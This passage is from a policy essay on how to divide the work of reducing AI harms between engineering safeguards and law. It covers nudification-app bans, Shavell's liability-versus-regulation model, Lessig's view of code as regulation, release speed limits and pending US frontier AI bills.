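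The first day is early to judge enforcement, and some of the sites may not have broken the law in the test, because the woman in the photograph did not exist. But the sites had more than four months to prepare after the final text was published. Some of the enforcement arrangements were also unfinished. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

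The European Commission pressed Apple, Google and Meta, which lead users to these tools, on how they were keeping nudifiers off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). This may well achieve more than fining the sites, because Mantzarlis found that they still depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and those companies have offices, assets and reputations in Europe.

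Minnesota went further than any other US state by banning website operators and software developers from letting users nudify realistic images of identifiable people. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the law violated free speech. A district judge refused to block it, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months, but on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). Masnick, in *Nudify stories*, had no sympathy for xAI but considered the law far too broad. As with the California and Hawaii laws on election deepfakes, a law passed quickly can do very little for victims if a court soon suspends it.

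### What the laws need engineers to work out

Even well-drafted laws on these images depend on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. Most of these laws apply only if the picture shows a real, identifiable person. This is usually easy to establish for a face swap, which uses someone's photograph. A fully synthetic image may only resemble someone, and Mai and colleagues found no official guidance on how close the resemblance must be. Software and people also judge likeness differently. In many of these pictures the face may not be visible, and it isn't clear whether tattoos or skin marks would be reliable evidence in a generated image.

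Laws against the tools are harder to write because they must define which tools they cover. The laws in Texas and in England and Wales depend on whether the maker intended the system for abuse. They cover a site that advertises undressing but probably not a general image editor whose owner was careless. Minnesota's law depends instead on what a service lets people do. It covers the careless owner but risks catching ordinary software, because people also fill in part of a picture to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. A user can also combine two parts that are not obviously nudifiers on their own, such as a general editing model and a small add-on file trained on pictures of one woman.

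Checking a suspicious model by asking it for pictures could create new intimate images of a victim, or illegal ones of a child. Researchers have found a partial alternative that doesn't generate pictures. They feed random noise through a model and its add-on, record the activity inside, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of add-ons made for sexual abuse images. The method can identify a type of content but not yet a particular person, so a hosting site can't use it to check whether a file targets the woman who has asked for its removal.

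A stricter approach would treat the model file itself as an illegal image. British and American guidance already treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, which stops people from hiding pictures in compressed files. A model is different because it rarely stores whole pictures. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tried to extract 350,000 of the most repeated images in a model's training data and recovered only 109 near copies. Small add-ons trained on a few photographs may memorise more, but researchers have studied them much less.

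Testing safeguards lawfully is also difficult. A 2026 British statute lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce these images, but the scheme is not yet operating, and the United States has no equivalent. xAI told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. For images of children, outside researchers still have almost no lawful way to check such a claim.

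## How to divide the work between engineering and law

People who want governments to leave AI harms mainly to engineers usually rely on a short inference:

1. Technical safeguards arrive sooner than legal remedies.
2. Earlier protection is better than later protection.
3. Safeguards will arrive just as quickly if governments rely on them.
4. Law should therefore stand back.

### Testing the inference

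Technical safeguards arrive sooner than legal remedies for some harms but not for others. Email providers were blocking spam before any court acted, but most websites ignored browsers' requests not to track people until California made a similar signal binding. The speed of safeguards is therefore, at most, a reason to leave particular kinds of harm to engineers.

Earlier protection is better if a technical safeguard and a legal remedy do the same job equally well, but often they don't. Character.AI announced its crisis message on the day Megan Garcia sued, but reporters who tested it rarely saw it. Sony BMG's copy protection reached shops quickly but made customers' computers easier to attack. Safeguards also don't compensate people who have already been harmed.

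Much of the argument for relying on safeguards depends on a premise people rarely state, that relying on them won't slow them down. The dated histories come mostly from places where companies could expect lawsuits, fines or new statutes if they did nothing, so they may not show how fast safeguards would arrive without that threat. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the government changes the policy. OpenAI left its text watermark unused for about three years until a law required one. But email providers would probably have filtered spam whatever governments promised, because spam cost them money.

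Even if all the premises were true, they wouldn't justify waiting to legislate. Suppose a statute takes 30 months to pass and take effect, and it takes 24 months to learn that voluntary safeguards have failed. A legislature that starts immediately can protect people in month 30, while one that waits for the evidence can't until month 54. If law is slow, legislators have a reason to start early, though some of what they write will turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed.

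Thierer and Dickinson defend the narrower position that legislatures should hold off on new AI rules while existing law continues to apply. That position has little to do with how fast engineers work.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out in the 1980s when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that matter:

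- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, liability works better, because it leaves each company to decide how careful to be.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little to lose, which favours regulation.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims often don't sue, because they can't trace the harm or because each lost only a little, regulation is again better.
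- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only when someone has been hurt and sues, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

Shavell (1983) set out the mathematics in an earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the total cost of precautions and expected harm. A company that worries only about lawsuits instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *y* is the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

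Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company has $20 million, and victims sue half the time. The company will behave as if the harm were only $10 million. A precaution that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% would save society $5 million on average, but it would save the company only $500,000, so the company won't take it.

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model because the regulator can't see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk companies then spend too much on safety and high-risk companies too little. Combining regulation with liability is usually best, because every company meets a modest standard and the riskier ones go beyond it for fear of damages. The standard can therefore be lower than it would have to be without liability.

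There are two exceptions. If companies have very few assets, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing to the standard. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability is enough without a standard.

The model's only measure is the total cost of precautions and accidents. It leaves out whether victims are compensated and whether a rule respects people's rights, so it can't settle by itself how to divide the work between engineering and law.

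### Two AI harms under Shavell's conditions

Garcia's case against Character.AI concerns a harm for which a victim's family could sue. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2025. The company knew more than a regulator because it could read its own chatbots' conversations and a regulator couldn't. There was a reasonable chance of a lawsuit because parents can often find the conversations on a child's phone. Google could have paid almost any award, but Character.AI is now bankrupt. Regulation would be easier to administer, since a court takes years over one death, whereas an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a crisis message appears.

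These conditions suggest combining liability with a modest standard, much as California's chatbot law, SB 243, does. The AI Frontiers article is more doubtful about liability, warning that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways nobody intended because people haven't yet agreed on what careful AI development looks like. This is a good reason to give judges a standard, but a weak reason to keep such cases out of court.

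The conditions favor engineering over law if a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. A large AI company might manage to pay $1 billion, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Victims would also struggle to prove that a particular model had helped, and the company would blame the criminal.

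The developer knows its model best, but the government knows more about weapons and who is trying to build them, and keeps some of that knowledge secret. Shavell extended his model to cases where only the regulator knows some fact about the risk. If companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm, and a regulator can correct this by raising the standard. Administrative cost also favours regulation because there are few companies to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories, the companies building the most capable models, at about five.

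Small harms spread over many people also call for a regulator. A hiring system that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants may do a lot of damage in total, but few of them will know enough to sue.

### Code as a regulator

Shavell treats law as the source of rules and companies as responding to them. In *Lex Informatica*, Joel Reidenberg (1997), a law professor at Fordham University, argued that engineers make rules too, because the design of a network imposes rules on its users, often without any decision by a legislature. He argued that policymakers should understand these rules and encourage useful ones.

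Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* describes four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes both the built environment and software code. A railway line between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart even if no law does. The constraints also depend on one another. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in shops because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. In the 1990s website operators couldn't tell, so the same ban would have failed online until somebody changed the code.

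If code constrains people too, keeping government out doesn't leave them unregulated. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) compared two ways to prove age online. One design could certify that a person is over 18 and reveal nothing else. Another could also hand over the person's name, address and citizenship. Both keep children out, but only the first protects adults' privacy. Which one engineers build depends on what the market or the law rewards. OpenAI's age check for ChatGPT is somewhere in between, because only the outside company that does the checking sees the user's face or passport.

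The most serious objection to leaving AI safety to engineers is that private companies end up settling questions about people's rights. This happens when YouTube's matching software blocks a video, or when a chatbot company's system decides that an adult is probably 15. The people affected have no vote or chance to object beforehand, and any appeal usually goes to the same company. By contrast, people can campaign against a bill and challenge a statute in court, as opponents of several deepfake laws did successfully. Lessig still thought it right to let the market develop first, provided that people then tested the result against constitutional values.

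Lessig's critics worry more about what governments would do with code. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, from an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to his view that the choice of rules is too important to leave to the market. It gives the example of a speed bump, which enforces a limit far better than a sign but can delay an ambulance. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was concerned that because people's ideas about privacy come partly from their experience of new technology, a government that shapes the technology can also distort the ideas people would use to judge it.

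Both objections are about rules that are hard to notice or contest, whether they come from a company or a government. The laws protecting digital locks involved both, because Congress gave legal force to whatever restrictions a copyright owner chose. A safer arrangement is for legislators to state the goal publicly, leave the method to engineers, and give people harmed by mistakes a way to appeal.

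### Instruments that combine the two

Legislators have several ways to do this, and they differ in how much they leave to engineers.

| Instrument | What the law sets | What engineers decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required result with a code of practice | The result | The method, with the code as a guide | EU duty to mark AI-generated content |
| Removal deadline | The time allowed | How to find and remove the material | 48-hour rule for intimate images in the US |
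| Liability with a safe harbour | Who pays, and which practices earn protection | Whether to adopt those practices | California's SB 813 (proposed) |
| Technology-forcing rule | A standard and a date | What to invent | US Clean Air Act of 1970 |
| Speed limit | How fast a company may scale up | What to build within the limit | SAFE AI Act (US draft) |

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content can adapt because officials can revise a code of practice without a new statute. But the duty can still entrench a weak tool. Modest editing can defeat a text watermark, yet a company that has followed the code has little reason to look for something better. Officials could reduce this problem by setting a minimum detection rate for edited text and raising it as methods improve.

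A removal deadline requires much less expertise from the regulator, because anyone can check whether a platform removed a picture within 48 hours. It works only when a victim can identify the harm, and it takes effect only after the picture is online.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it follows stated good practice. SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it, would have shielded AI developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by outside bodies. Under an older safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website doesn't owe damages for what its users copied if it removes infringing material promptly after a complaint and meets some other conditions. This is why the trial court twice ruled for YouTube against Viacom.

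Safe harbours give companies certainty and a reason to adopt good practice early. But in Shavell's model, the riskiest companies do more than the standard requires because they might have to pay damages. A complete shield removes that possibility for every company that meets the standard, so none would do more than it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about one blueprint for frontier AI. Liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences, but the blueprint states it only as a principle, not as a usable standard. Legislators could compromise by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

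Technology-forcing rules would be harder to write for advanced AI than they were for cars, because engineers could already measure car exhaust. The Institute notes that the duties in the blueprint depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Companies would have to develop those methods as well as the safeguards, and they would have some incentive to make the evaluations lenient.

### Limiting the speed of release

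The pacing problem is different if a government can slow the technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a formal argument for doing so. In its model, people learn about a technology by doing, because wider use reveals its effects, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because a company can't reverse a release, and waiting delays the benefits.

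An invented example shows why a company and society might want different release speeds. At full release, a new system has a 60% chance of benefiting society by 10 a year and a 40% chance of harming society by 10 a year. Releasing it at a tenth of full scale for a year would show which it is, but nobody can learn this without some release. The company gets all the benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm.

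| Plan for two years | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full release immediately | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| A tenth in year one, then full release only if beneficial | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| No release in year one, then full release | 2.0 | 5.2 |

Full release is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to society each year. The cautious plan is worth 0.2 in the first year but 5.6 in the second, because the system reaches full scale only if it is beneficial. Society therefore prefers the cautious plan, while the company prefers full release. Capping the release at one tenth of full scale in the first year would fix this. A total ban for a year would be worse than no restriction, because nobody would learn whether the system is beneficial.

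Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A company may go slower than the cap without penalty, so it can respond to dangers that the regulator doesn't know about. Society benefits when it does, because a company that bears only part of the harm will slow down only when caution is also in society's interest. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the adaptive cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. They also prove that it is the only policy with this property that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

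Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slowing the technology's spread gives researchers time to find technical fixes and legislators time to write rules, both of which can reduce the harm itself. They assume that both tasks become harder, or at least no easier, as the technology spreads. A speed limit would then help engineers as well as legislators, whichever of them is quicker.

The model has one company and a regulator who can measure scale and enforce an absolute limit. Real companies have rivals, some of them abroad, and a cap on one might send its customers to another. The regulator also needs enough evidence to set a sensible cap. Some people in the industry want to work on these problems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately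 pacing automated AI development. A bill responding to the statement, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have a federal agency track, but not limit, how far AI systems are improving themselves.

### Frontier AI bills and state laws

States passed the first US laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. They must also report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. These laws leave nearly all the engineering decisions to the companies, but make them publish their plans and answer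 for breaking them. The weakness is that a company can publish a plan that promises very little.

Congress has been slower. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have overridden some state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this clause focused on laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

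Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the part on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considers fast for Congress on any subject. Progress then slowed, and none of the eleven AI bills that got through committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

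The main dispute was over state laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), preferred uniform standards to fifty different sets of state rules. The AI Frontiers article adds that small companies would struggle most to follow them all. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

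Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the timing of the July bill, which would have overridden state laws immediately and with no expiry date, while the private auditors meant to check companies' safety work would have taken years to establish. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such auditors, argued in comments published by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law can, so independent verifiers would do better than fixed rules. He may be right about the eventual system, but that doesn't justify overriding state laws before the auditors are in place.

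By early December 2026, the debate had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government requires | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
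|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised, Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft: Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Regulator may impose them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Shavell's combination of rules and liability, because it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as a floor that states may build on. The Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

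If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage.

Whether government or private firms do the testing also affects speed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But it warns that a rule requiring tests before release is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Such a law could therefore be in effect for years before it prevented much harm.

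None of the three proposals is law, and the executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Executive action is much quicker than legislation, but a president can drop such a policy much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

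### How engineers and lawyers judge the same fix

Engineers and lawyers often disagree about what makes a safeguard successful. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) examines this disagreement in disputes about training AI models on copyrighted work. Developers can respond to these disputes by filtering a model's output or by using machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Engineers usually judge these fixes by what the model produces, and consider the problem solved if its answers are indistinguishable from those of a model trained without the disputed work.

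Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer who copied books without permission is still liable even if a technical fix works perfectly. In their view the infringement was complete when the developer copied the books, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. A filter may reduce the damages, but it can't undo the copying. Similarly, a developer that broke a licence when it collected the data has still broken it after the model forgets the data. The researchers therefore want developers to keep records, before training begins, that prove where their data came from.

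Their starting point, that training without permission infringes copyright, is disputed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge held in 2025 that training on books was fair use, and so lawful, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The ruling still supports their distinction, because the result for the pirated books depended on how the company had acquired them, and a better filter would not have changed that result.

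A product can also pass the legal test but fail the engineer's, as Californian websites did if they disclosed that they ignored Do Not Track. Legislators can avoid some of these mismatches by choosing a test that fits the harm. They should require tests of a model's behaviour if the danger lies in what it will do next, and records if the wrong lies in how a company obtained its data. If someone has already lost money, the remedy is to pay them.

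Italy's dispute with OpenAI raised both engineering and legal questions. Engineers could add an age check, but no new control could settle whether OpenAI had a proper legal basis for the training it had already done on Italians' personal data.
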